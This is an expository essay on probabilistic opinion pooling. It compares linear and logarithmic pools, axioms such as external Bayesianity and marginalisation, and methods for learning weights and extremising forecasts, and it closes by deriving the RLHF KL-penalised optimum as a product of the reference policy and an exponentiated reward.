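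The linear pool has the marginalisation property, and it is essentially the only rule that does. McConway proved this in 1981, a year after a closely related result by János Aczél and Carl Wagner. Dietrich and List explain that the property is equivalent to *eventwise independence*, which means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the sources give that event. When there are at least three outcomes, the linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation.

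To see why, write D(a) for the pooled probability of an event to which the sources give the list of probabilities a. Dietrich and List note that the function D has to be the same for every event. If two events exclude each other, their pooled probabilities must add up, so

$$D(a + b) = D(a) + D(b)$$

Only weighted sums with non-negative weights satisfy this and stay between zero and one. Unanimity preservation then makes the weights sum to one. Without it, the group could also mix in a fixed distribution of its own, the additive counterpart of g. With only two outcomes, the additivity condition requires only that their probabilities sum to one, so the logarithmic pool satisfies it too.

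By the same argument, a group cannot give a source more weight on the topics it knows best. Suppose we give source 1 a weight of 0.7 for A and source 2 a weight of 0.7 for C, with the other source getting 0.3 each time. The linear averages are 0.43 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.43 for C, which add up to 1.23.

Dietrich and List's arguments about eventwise independence bear on how much the marginalisation property matters. They give two practical arguments for independence. It lets a panel divide a large problem into separate questions, and it stops whoever sets the agenda from changing the probability of snow by adding hail to the list of possible events. They also argue that independence is implausible for artificial combinations of events, because there is no obvious reason why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore what the members think about snow and wind separately.

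*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives an example of the information that a group can waste in this way. Mr X does not know whether former president Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, so he asks two political science professors for probabilities that cover both Nixon's residence and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers show that one professor should get all the weight. But a linear pool with fixed weights gives the same probabilities for the residence whether or not Mr X looks at what the professors said about extraterrestrials. I think this is more of an objection to fixed weights than to the marginalisation property, because a logarithmic pool with fixed weights would not reduce the unreliable professor's weight either.

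### The conflict between the two properties

In another 1984 paper, *A Conflict between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions*, Genest showed that a pooling rule satisfying both external Bayesianity and the marginalisation property must ignore every opinion but one.

We can see why from what happens when a group updates a linear pool, since the marginalisation property and unanimity preservation leave only linear pools. The result is a linear pool of the updated distributions with new weights:

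$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,c_i}{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}, \qquad c_i = \sum_y p_i(y)\,L(y)$$

The number cᵢ is the probability that source i gave to the evidence before seeing it. In the running example, this formula changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.73 and 0.27. Unless one source has all the weight, some evidence will shift the weights and change the answer.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites O'Hagan and colleagues for the stronger claim that no formula has both properties. This is true if we exclude rules that copy a single expert. The paper also reports that Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, object to judging pooling rules in this way. They argue that the pooled distribution is not any individual's belief, so it need not behave as an individual's probabilities should.

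This objection is reasonable when the pool is only a summary for someone else to read. It is weaker when a group repeatedly acts on its pooled probabilities, because people can then exploit the order of pooling and updating, whether or not we think of the group as an individual. They can also exploit the choice of outcomes, so the group has to decide which inconsistency would harm it more. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana argue against a different assumption, that the opinion of a group of Bayesians always has to be a single probability distribution.

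### Preserving independence between events

*Probabilistic independence*, which is different from eventwise independence, holds when learning that one event has occurred does not change the probability of another. If every source regards rain and wind as independent in this sense, one might expect the pool to do so too.

The linear pool does not preserve independence. Suppose source 1 gives rain and wind a probability of 80% each, source 2 gives them 20% each, and both treat the two as independent. The equal-weight linear pool gives rain 50% and wind 50%, but it gives both together 34%, not the 25% that independence would require. The probability is higher because rain is evidence that source 1 was right, and source 1 also gives wind a high probability.

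The logarithmic pool gives each of the four combinations of rain and wind exactly 25%. If every source's distribution is a product of one factor for rain and one for wind, the weighted product of those distributions has the same form. One of Faria and Smith's main reasons for relying on external Bayesianity is that the multiplicative rules it leads to tend to preserve independence between variables, including independence that holds only once we know the value of a third variable.

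However, the logarithmic pool is only guaranteed to preserve independence when the outcomes are all the combinations of the variables' values. Suppose both sources give 25% to each of the four combinations of rain or no rain and wind or no wind, but we also divide the rainy and windy outcome by wind direction. Source 1 gives 24% to rain with a north wind and 1% to rain with a south wind, and source 2 does the reverse. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives rain 41%, wind 41% and both together 12%, whereas independence would require 17%.

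Dietrich and List cite Genest and Wagner's 1987 result that a wide class of pooling rules fails to preserve independence. No linear, logarithmic or multiplicative rule preserves independence between all events unless it copies a single source. Dietrich and List also doubt that a group should want to preserve all independence, because two events can be independent in everyone's opinion by accident. They find it more plausible to preserve only the independence that reflects causal structure.

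### Shared and private information

External Bayesianity is about evidence that every source sees. Dietrich and List argue that the choice of rule depends on whether the sources' existing opinions come from shared or private information. At one extreme, all sources have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, as might happen after a long discussion. At the other, they have a common prior based on shared background knowledge, and each has then learned something the others do not know.

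In the private case, both axioms behind the logarithmic pool lose their appeal. Unanimity preservation would keep the two doctors with separate tests at the 30% they both report, although their combined evidence supports a higher figure. If n members each update by the same L, but for different private reasons, external Bayesianity would have the group update by L, although it has n pieces of evidence and should update by L to the power n.

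Dietrich and List therefore propose a different axiom, *individualwise Bayesianity*. If only source i receives the evidence L, then pooling afterwards should give the same result as pooling first and updating the group's distribution on L:

$$F(p_1,\dots,p_i^L,\dots,p_n) = F(p_1,\dots,p_n)^L$$

The logarithmic pool violates this axiom because it raises the likelihood L from source i's evidence to the power wᵢ. Suppose only source 1 sees the evidence that favours A by four to one. With equal weights, that evidence favours A by only two to one in the logarithmic pool, which gives A a probability of 31%. If the group had instead updated its pooled distribution on the same evidence, A's probability would have been 47%.

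They prove that the only rules that satisfy the new axiom are

$$P(x) \;\propto\; P_0(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x)$$

where P₀ is a fixed distribution. The proof is short. Let P₀ be what the rule returns when every source has a uniform distribution. Updating a uniform distribution with a likelihood equal to p₁ turns it into p₁. Hence, by the axiom, changing the first source from uniform to p₁ multiplies the group's distribution by p₁. Repeating this step for each of the other sources gives the formula. Unlike the uniqueness theorems for the logarithmic pool, this one needs no locality condition.

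The choice of P₀ depends on what the sources have in common. If the sources share no background information, Dietrich and List think the group's distribution should be uniform whenever every source's is. This requirement makes P₀ uniform, and the rule becomes the plain product. If the sources share a prior p₀, setting P₀ proportional to p₀ to the power 1 − n gives the correction that raised the two doctors' 30% to about 62%.

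The plain product and the equal-weight logarithmic pool are easy to confuse because they rank the outcomes in the same order. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026), which combines two distributions by an unweighted product, states that its rule fails external Bayesianity and that comparing only the most probable outcomes cannot distinguish between rules in this family. In the running example, B comes first under both rules, with 63% under the logarithmic pool and 86% under the plain product, so any test of which rule is better has to compare the probabilities themselves.

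Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, considered a decision maker who treats the experts' probabilities as data. They derived a product formula for experts whose reports are independent given whether the event occurs. They also showed that a form of linear pool that includes the decision maker's own prior is the right Bayesian answer if she has specified only the average values she expects the experts to report and imposes a certain consistency condition. This makes me less confident in Dietrich and List's claim that the linear pool has no epistemic justification, although a decision maker who knew more about how the experts' reports relate to the truth would generally want a different formula.

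Most groups fall between the two extremes, sharing some information but not all of it. *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (Dietrich, 2004) gives a more complex rule that works for any overlap between people's information.

### A case for the logarithmic pool with private information

*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) seems to contradict Dietrich and List, because it defends the logarithmic pool for sources that do have private information. Its benchmark is *supra-Bayesianism*, which treats other people's announced opinions as evidence and updates on them by Bayes' theorem. In the paper's model, all sources start from the same prior, which gives every outcome a positive probability. Each source learns that the truth lies in some set of outcomes, updates, and announces its full distribution. The sources also know which sets the others could have learned,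 so each announcement reveals the set behind it. The supra-Bayesian answer is then the prior conditioned on the intersection of the sets the sources learned.

Suppose someone rolls a fair die, source 1 learns that the result is even, and source 2 learns that it is greater than three. Together they know that it is four or six. The logarithmic pool correctly gives these two results 50% each. The equal-weight linear pool gives them a third each and leaves a sixth each for two and five, even though source 2 has ruled out two and source 1 has ruled out five.

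Baccelli and Stewart prove that the logarithmic pool always matches the supra-Bayesian answer in this model, for any non-zero weights that sum to one. The linear pool with positive weights matches it only if all the sources have learned the same thing. If a result lies outside any source's set, that source gives it zero probability, which vetoes it in the logarithmic pool. Among the remaining results, every source's distribution is proportional to the prior, so their weighted geometric mean is too. People usually count vetoes as a defect of the logarithmic pool, but they are why it works here. They are safe only because the model excludes false information, since a source that wrongly ruled out the truth would make the pool rule it out too.

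The two papers are compatible because the evidence in Baccelli and Stewart's model only eliminates outcomes. Its likelihood under each outcome is therefore zero or one, and raising either number to a fractional power leaves it unchanged. The doctors' separate tests changed the odds of disease without ruling it in or out, and the logarithmic pool left their probability at 30%.

However, we can describe the doctors' problem in a way that fits the model. Let each outcome specify whether the patient has the disease and what both tests showed. Each doctor has then ruled out every outcome in which her own test had a different result. If the doctors announce their distributions over these detailed outcomes, the logarithmic pool gives the disease a probability of about 62%, which is correct. If they report only the probability of disease, they merge the outcomes before pooling, and the pool gives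 30%. Because the logarithmic pool lacks the marginalisation property, the doctors get the correct answer here only by reporting much more than the number they care about. Baccelli and Stewart acknowledge that announcing full distributions is a very strong requirement. They regard their test as a minimal standard, but the linear pool fails it.

### A likelihood that every source accepts

External Bayesianity also assumes that the sources interpret new evidence in the same way. Genest's theorem is about groups whose members share a likelihood, meaning that they agree on how probable the evidence would be under each outcome, though they may disagree about which outcome is true. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes that the property does not apply to models with separate data and likelihoods, only to models that share a likelihood and differ in their priors.

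People often disagree about likelihoods. Two doctors might agree that a test came back positive but disagree about how accurate the test is. If they update with likelihoods L₁ and L₂ and then pool logarithmically, the result is the same as pooling their priors and updating on

$$L_1(x)^{w_1}\,L_2(x)^{w_2}$$

This geometric average may not describe any possible test, because its probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose one doctor thinks that 90% of patients with the disease test positive, and the other thinks only 10% do. With equal weights, the averages are 30% for a positive result and 30% for a negative one, which add up to only 60%. The doctors could agree on a single likelihood instead, but external Bayesianity does not determine which one.

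Whether the sources share a likelihood can also depend on how they describe the outcomes. In the running example, both sources agree that the evidence is four times as probable under A as under B or C. If they merge A and B into one outcome, source 1 considers the evidence 2.8 times as probable under the merged outcome as under C, because it thinks A is more likely than B. For source 2, the ratio is only 1.15. A group that relies on external Bayesianity therefore needs outcomes detailed enough for everyone to accept the same likelihood. For preferences, it is not clear what the likelihood would be.

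Even when its members share a likelihood, a group that satisfies external Bayesianity can't use the evidence to learn which members to trust. The linear pool raised source 1's weight to 0.73 after the evidence matched source 1's expectation, but an externally Bayesian logarithmic pool must keep the same weights before and after a shared update. Faria and Smith report Lindley's criticism that it seems perverse to fix the weights in advance when later evidence may show who the better forecasters are.

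They themselves propose weakening the axiom. The group first agrees on a graph of which variables directly influence which others. It then pools each variable's distribution, given the variables that influence it, using separate weights for each variable. External Bayesianity has to hold only for evidence that leaves the agreed graph intact. For example, a panel on flood risk could give a meteorologist more weight on rainfall and a hydrologist more weight on how rainfall leads to floods. The hydrologist's weight could also depend on how much rain fell, if she knows more about extreme storms than about ordinary ones.

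## Choosing the weights, and the record in forecasting

The panel on flood risk still has to decide how much weight to give the meteorologist and the hydrologist. The axioms do not determine these weights. External Bayesianity requires the weights to sum to one, but it holds whether source 1 has a weight of 0.1 or 0.9. In the running example, that choice moves A's pooled probability from 3% to 51%.

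Equal weights are the usual starting point. Neyman and Roughgarden consider them sensible when a group cannot predict which source will be less informed. They also note that the linear pool frequently outperforms more sophisticated methods, which often overfit, picking up accidents of past questions that do not recur. But with equal weights, a panel with three hydrologists from the same institute gives that institute three votes, as with the copies of source 1.

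### Weights from the opinions alone

Some methods calculate weights from the sources' distributions without using outcomes. One uses the weights that give the pool the highest entropy, on the grounds that a group unsure whom to trust should claim as little knowledge as possible. Another minimises the sum of KL(source‖pool) over the sources.

*Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) compares these methods on an example with four experts. Each expert gives a distribution for the probability that a unit survives a trial, and the unit then survives nine trials out of ten. The first two rows below use only the experts' distributions, while the last two also use the trial results.

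| Mean of the expert's distribution | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum entropy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimum KL(source‖pool) | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bayesian, Dirichlet prior | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian, logistic-normal prior | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Maximum entropy gives all the weight to the vaguest expert, who in this example also predicted the trials worst. That expert's distribution gave the observed result a probability of 0.163, compared with 0.256 for the best expert's and 0.254 for a pool with equal weights. Vagueness is a poor reason to give an expert more weight, and here the group would have done better with equal weights.

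### A prior on the weights

The Bayesian rows treat the weights as unknown quantities. The group starts with a prior distribution over possible sets of weights, p(w). Carvalho and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for numbers that sum to one, and a more flexible alternative called the logistic-normal. Each set of weights w produces a logarithmic pool P_w for the unknown quantity θ. The group then favours weights whose pool gave the data a high probability:

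$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(w)\int L(\theta)\,P_w(\theta)\,d\theta$$

L(θ) is the likelihood of the data. This lets evidence change the weights, so the group gives up external Bayesianity.

The group may not learn much about the weights from data. Carvalho and colleagues simulated three experts whose distributions had means of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with data in which half the trials succeeded. The weights shifted toward the middle expert, as they should, but considerable uncertainty remained even after 10,000 trials, because the data bear on the weights only through θ. Even if the group learned θ exactly, it would have only that one number to judge the pools by, and several different pools could make that number fairly probable.

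Sometimes no amount of data can identify the weights. For example, if three Gaussian sources have the same variance and means of 0, 5 and 10, giving all the weight to the middle source produces the same pool as splitting it equally between the outer two. The pool could still predict well, but it would be impossible to tell from its predictions which sources deserved the credit.

Carvalho and colleagues also reanalysed an influenza outbreak that infected 512 of the 763 boys at an English boarding school. They pooled two distributions for the number of people one case infects. One was vague, and the other came from earlier influenza studies and had a mean of 1.5. The virus spread unusually fast, and the average weight on the vague distribution rose from 0.5 to 0.77. This protected the analysis from a misleading expert opinion, although the 95% interval for the weight ran from 0.21 to 0.99.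 In a model of bowhead whale numbers, the interval for the corresponding weight was 0.02 to 0.91, and the results barely depended on the weight.

### Scoring rules and their matching pools

Repeated forecasts give a group much more to learn from, but the group first needs a way to score them. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The logarithmic score is proper, and so is the quadratic score, which for an outcome x is

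$$2p(x) - \sum_y p(y)^2$$

*Log loss* is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

Neyman and Roughgarden showed that each proper scoring rule has a matching pooling rule. Let G(p) be the score that someone who believes p expects from reporting p, and let g(p) be the gradient of G, the list of its slopes with respect to each probability. The matching pool P averages these gradients:

$$g(P) = \sum_i w_i\, g(p_i)$$

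For the quadratic score, G is the sum of the squared probabilities and g(p) is 2p, so averaging the gradients gives the linear pool. For the logarithmic score, G is the sum of p log p and g(p) is log p + 1. Averaging the gradients then means averaging log probabilities, which gives the logarithmic pool after rescaling.

The difference between two entries of the gradient is the difference between the scores a forecaster would get from those two outcomes. For the matching pool, this difference equals the average difference across the sources. The pool's advantage over the sources' average score is therefore the same whichever outcome occurs, as long as the pool gave that outcome a positive probability.

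The table shows this advantage in the running example with equal weights.

| Gain over the sources' average score | If A or C occurs | If B occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic score, logarithmic pool | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Logarithmic score, linear pool | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| Quadratic score, linear pool | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Quadratic score, logarithmic pool | −0.22 | 0.54 |

Neyman and Roughgarden's *max-min* theorem extends their result on guaranteed gains to every proper scoring rule. Under any such rule, no other forecast has a higher minimum gain than the matching pool. If another forecast q did at least as well as the pool on every outcome, a person who believed the pool's probabilities would lose nothing by reporting q instead, which cannot happen under a proper score. Neyman and Roughgarden illustrate the guarantee with an agent who subcontracts a forecast to several experts and pays each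 a share of the score. The agent profits in every case by reporting the matching pool, unless the experts all agree.

The guarantee concerns only the sources' average score, so a group that knows how its sources' evidence overlaps may be able to do much better.

The theorem also does not determine which score to use, and Neyman and Roughgarden treat that choice as a value judgement. The logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, which suits someone preparing for hurricanes. A political consultant looking for close races may not care about that difference, so the quadratic score and the linear pool may suit the consultant better.

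### Learning weights from repeated forecasts

Matching the pool to the score also makes good weights easier to find. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, for the logarithmic and quadratic scores among others, the matching pool's score is a *concave* function of the weights, so a search that keeps moving uphill will not get stuck at a poor local optimum. A mismatched pool's score may not be concave. Suppose two sources give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and it happens. Their quadratic scores are −0.62 and 0.50, which average −0.06. If the pool's score were concave, equal weights would score at least that average, but the equal-weight logarithmic pool gives 25% and scores −0.125.

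In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden use this property to learn weights for the logarithmic pool over T rounds. In each round, the algorithm chooses weights before it sees the forecasts, then incurs the pool's log loss on the outcome. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight. They aim for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that average regret per round tends to zero. Matching the best fixed weights is harder than matching the best single source, because a well-weighted pool can beat every source in it.

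The algorithm has to choose its weights before it receives the forecasts, because otherwise it could imitate other pooling rules. Given forecasts of 90% and 50%, for instance, it could put a weight of about 0.39 on the first and reproduce the linear pool's 70%.

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can succeed. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the algorithm starts with equal weights. In the first round, source 1 gives an outcome a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, source 2 gives it 50%, and the outcome occurs. The logarithmic pool gives it about e⁻⁵⁰, so the algorithm's loss is about 50, while source 2's is 0.69. If source 2 then forecasts every remaining round perfectly, the algorithm can never make up the difference. Starting with more weight on source 2 would not help, because an adversary who sees the weights can swap the two sources. The linear pool would have given the outcome 25%, for a loss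 of only 1.39.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that every source is calibrated. An adversary can still choose how the sources' forecasts relate to one another, but calibrated sources seldom give tiny probabilities to things that happen. With three possible outcomes, the chance that a calibrated source gives the actual outcome a probability of one in a million or less is at most three in a million.

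Their algorithm, a form of *online mirror descent*, starts from equal weights. After each round, it finds how the pool's loss L would have changed with each weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_y P(y)\log p_i(y) \;-\; \log p_i(x)$$

This is negative when source i gave the actual outcome x a higher log probability than its average under the pool. In the running example with equal weights, if A occurs, the derivative is −0.91 for source 1 and 2.49 for source 2, so weight moves towards source 1. The update is

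$$\left(w_i^{\text{new}}\right)^{\alpha-1} = w_i^{\alpha-1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} + c$$

Here α is a fixed number between 0 and ½, η is a small step size, and c makes the new weights sum to one. Because the exponent α − 1 is negative, a positive derivative lowers the weight. Small weights change slowly, so a few bad rounds don't eliminate a source.

With m sources and n outcomes, the expected regret is at most of order

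$$m^{(3-\alpha)/2}\, n\,\sqrt{T}\,\log T$$

The average regret per round therefore tends to zero, but the guarantee is of little practical use. With two sources and two outcomes, the proof ensures an average regret below 0.1 only after roughly a hundred billion rounds, though the algorithm may do far better in practice than this worst-case bound. For the quadratic score and linear pool, Neyman and Roughgarden's earlier bound gives the same assurance after about 7,200 rounds and does not need calibration.

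The same rate holds under a slightly weaker assumption than calibration, that no source understates any outcome's probability by more than a constant factor. Even this assumption excludes the overconfident experts a group would most want the algorithm to detect, those who nearly rule out something that later happens.

### Independent evidence and more extreme forecasts

All these methods make the weights sum to one, which may be the wrong total. Suppose five forecasters start at 50% on a yes-or-no question, and each moves to 70% after seeing some evidence. If they all read the same article, the group forecast should be 70%. If each found an independent clue, their log-odds should add, so each forecaster gets a weight of one and the weights total five.

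A simple model covers the cases in between. Let each of n forecasters see a signal of equal quality with Gaussian noise, and let ρ be the correlation between any two forecasters' noise. Bayes' theorem then gives each forecaster the same weight, and the weights sum to

$$W = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between the errors | Sum of weights | Pooled forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | 99% |
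| 0.2 | 2.78 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 70% |

With a correlation of 0.5, W stays below two no matter how many forecasters join. Even a large crowd may therefore justify only modest sharpening if its members read the same news.

Forecasting researchers call this adjustment *extremising*, because it pushes a pooled probability towards 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for it in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. The first is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end tend to pull the average towards one half. This effect arguably does not arise in an average of log-odds. The second is that forecasters hold different pieces of information, which also applies to the logarithmic pool.

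Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of different forecasts is never consistent with any set of information about the outcome, even when the individual forecasts are. They propose moving the average away from the *marginal mean*, which for a yes-or-no event is its overall probability before anyone sees evidence. The two doctors began at 10%, so their separate tests should raise the combined forecast above 30%, whereas moving it away from one half would lower it.

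### The record on real forecasts

The best-known test comes from Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. It used predictions of 69 geopolitical events from over 1,300 experts. With many more experts than events, a separate weight for each expert would have been almost impossible to estimate. Satopää and colleagues instead fitted a single parameter, a, and applied it to the geometric mean of the n experts' odds:

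$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}\right]^{a}$$

When a is one, this is the equal-weight logarithmic pool. A larger a extremises the result, and the weights then sum to a.

*Aggregating forecasts*, a later summary, reports that this rule had a better Brier score, which measures squared error, than the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and a linear pool with its own extremising adjustment. It did better even though its statistical assumptions did not fit the real forecasts.

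The ordinary logarithmic pool was one of the rules that lost in this test. The best performer averaged the log-odds and then extremised the result, and the test is better evidence for that method. The method breaks external Bayesianity whenever *a* differs from one, so it is not the rule that the axioms single out. Neyman and Roughgarden nevertheless cite this paper as evidence that the logarithmic pool often outperforms the linear pool, as does Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

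In Jaime Sevilla's 2021 comparison on questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the geometric mean of odds also did better than the average probability. His follow-up, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, reports that an extremising factor Neyman had derived from theory performed well on Metaculus data, although it was not clear that the theory applied there. This is useful evidence because a factor derived from theory is less likely to overfit than one fitted to the questions.

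Results from a single website can still mislead. For example, a rule that takes the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities without rescaling would combine forecasts of 10% and 90% into 30% for "yes", but it would also give 30% for "no" if someone reversed the question's wording. Such a rule could score well on questions where forecasters had overestimated the chance of "yes", even though it isn't a sensible way to combine opinions. The best extremising factor can also change if forecasters become less cautious over time.

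*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool, using the example of two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%, while the average probability is 5.5%. If one of the experts is right and the group has no idea which, 5.5% is correct by the rules of probability. If both are calibrated but have different information, neither figure is necessarily right. The disagreement over pooling methods is partly about why the experts differ, and scores on past questions can show which explanation fits a particular crowd better.

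Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) applied many methods to geopolitical forecasting tournaments, from simple averages and prediction markets to weighted averages that need data on past performance. They separated the effects on accuracy into bias, information and noise. This distinction matters for choosing weights because averaging can cancel random noise but not an error that all the forecasters share.

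All these tests rely on an event that either happens or does not, and a preference between condolence letters has no such outcome. A developer could test how well a pool predicts people's future choices, but the best weights would then depend on whose choices were in the test. The case for extremising is also weaker, because ten people's mild preferences for one letter can be independent evidence that it is better only if there is some fact about its quality that their preferences help to reveal.

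## Why the RLHF optimum is a product of two distributions

In RLHF, developers choose an objective, the average reward minus beta times the standard KL penalty. The policy that maximises it is a product of the reference policy and a distribution derived from the reward, so developers don't have to pick a pooling rule or estimate weights from past outcomes.

### Solving the objective

Call the objective for a single prompt J(π). Expanding the KL divergence puts everything under one sum:

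$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\left[r(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right] = -\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

The last expression would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to one. We can make it do so by dividing by a normalising constant Z:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

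Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version for an agent's whole sequence of steps and traces the result to Sergey Levine's 2018 work on treating control as inference.

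Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion. The reference policy suggests coffee 70% of the time, tea 20% and cocoa 10%, and the reward model gives these replies rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With a beta of one, multiplying each reply's probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, 0.2 × 2.72 ≈ 0.54 and 0.1 × 7.39 ≈ 0.74. Dividing these products by their sum, 1.98, gives the policy in the fourth row below.

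| | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa | Average reward | KL(policy‖reference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Beta = 5 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Beta = 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Beta = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Beta = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Beta = 0.1 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | > 0.99 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

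With a beta of one, the best policy scores 1.02 − 0.34 ≈ 0.68 on the objective. The reference policy scores 0.40, and always suggesting cocoa scores 2 − 2.30 = −0.30.

The formula describes the target of training, which a real model may not reach. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference. A policy whose training is stopped early may not be the optimum for the beta in its objective.

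We can also run the formula backwards. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) gives the inverse, which it credits to Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 work on direct preference optimisation:

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

In the example with a beta of one, the log ratios are about −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. Adding log Z, which is 0.68, recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The same calculation works for any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference, so every such policy is optimal for some reward. We therefore learn something about a fine-tuned model from writing it as the reference times another factor only if we know the reward independently.

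### The pooling interpretation and its weights

The exponential of r(x)/β is proportional to the Luce distribution raised to the power 1/β, which gives the form that Vojnovic and Yun interpret as a logarithmic pool:

$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1}\; P_{\text{Luce}}(x)^{1/\beta}$$

The weights are thus 1 on the reference policy and 1/β on the Luce distribution. In the drink example, the Luce probabilities are about 0.09 for coffee, 0.24 for tea and 0.67 for cocoa.

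The formula combines a model with a reward, rather than the opinions of two people. It plays no part in resolving disagreements between annotators, because the reward model has already merged their judgements into one number per response, even though annotators often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of only 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects.

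Vojnovic and Yun describe the result as a weighted geometric average, but the weights sum to 1 + 1/β, which is more than one for every finite β. The sum is 2 when β is 1 and 11 when β is 0.1. In the terms used here, the result is therefore a multiplicative combination, not a logarithmic pool.

This matters for external Bayesianity. Suppose the user mentions a long night of work ahead. Under both the reference policy and the Luce distribution, this remark is four times as probable if the right suggestion is coffee as it is if the right suggestion is tea or cocoa. Updating the Luce distribution on the remark amounts to adding log 4, about 1.39, to coffee's reward. The table shows coffee's probability in the combined policy.

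| | Combine, then update | Update both, then combine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta = 1 | 69% | 90% |
| Beta = 0.5 | 29% | 87% |

Updating both distributions on the same evidence before combining them counts that evidence 1 + 1/β times. With β = 0.1, the evidence is counted 11 times, so four-to-one evidence would count as more than four million to one.

The combination can also differ from the two distributions even when they are identical. If the reference policy and the Luce distribution both matched source 1 in the earlier example, a beta of 0.1 would raise the probability of the leading response from 60% to over 99%.

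With a beta of one and no shared background information, the RLHF optimum is the plain product that Dietrich and List recommend for privately informed sources. But the reference policy and the reward probably do not reflect separate evidence. Fluent text is more probable under the reference policy, and annotators presumably like fluency too, so the product may count fluency twice.

External Bayesianity requires the weights to sum to one, which happens here only as beta goes to infinity, when the reward has no influence. There are two ways to restore the property without ignoring the reward, each with a drawback. Both are derived from the formulas above rather than proposed by Vojnovic and Yun.

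### Treating the reward as a fixed factor

One option is to treat the reference policy as the only source, with a weight of one. The exponential of r(x)/β is then g, the fixed factor in Genest and colleagues' general form. As with any such factor, combining and updating give the same result in either order. If only the reference policy is updated on the long night of work, coffee's probability is 69% with a beta of one, whichever step comes first. The general form requires g to be bounded, so the rewards must have an upper limit.

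The drawback is that there is only one source, so very little pooling remains. The reward also has to stay the same when new evidence arrives, which is an odd restriction for RLHF because new evidence about what people want typically comes from further comparisons and changes the reward model.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues take a similar view based on Bayesian statistics, interpreting the reference policy as a prior over responses, the exponential of r(x)/β as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. The exponentiated reward then acts as a likelihood, which Bayes' theorem multiplies by the prior without requiring weights that sum to one.

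Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O and set the probability that O is "yes", given response x, to the exponential of r(x). Rewards must therefore be zero or negative, since a probability cannot exceed one. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. Conditioning the reference policy on O being "yes" then gives the distribution of its responses given that they are inoffensive.

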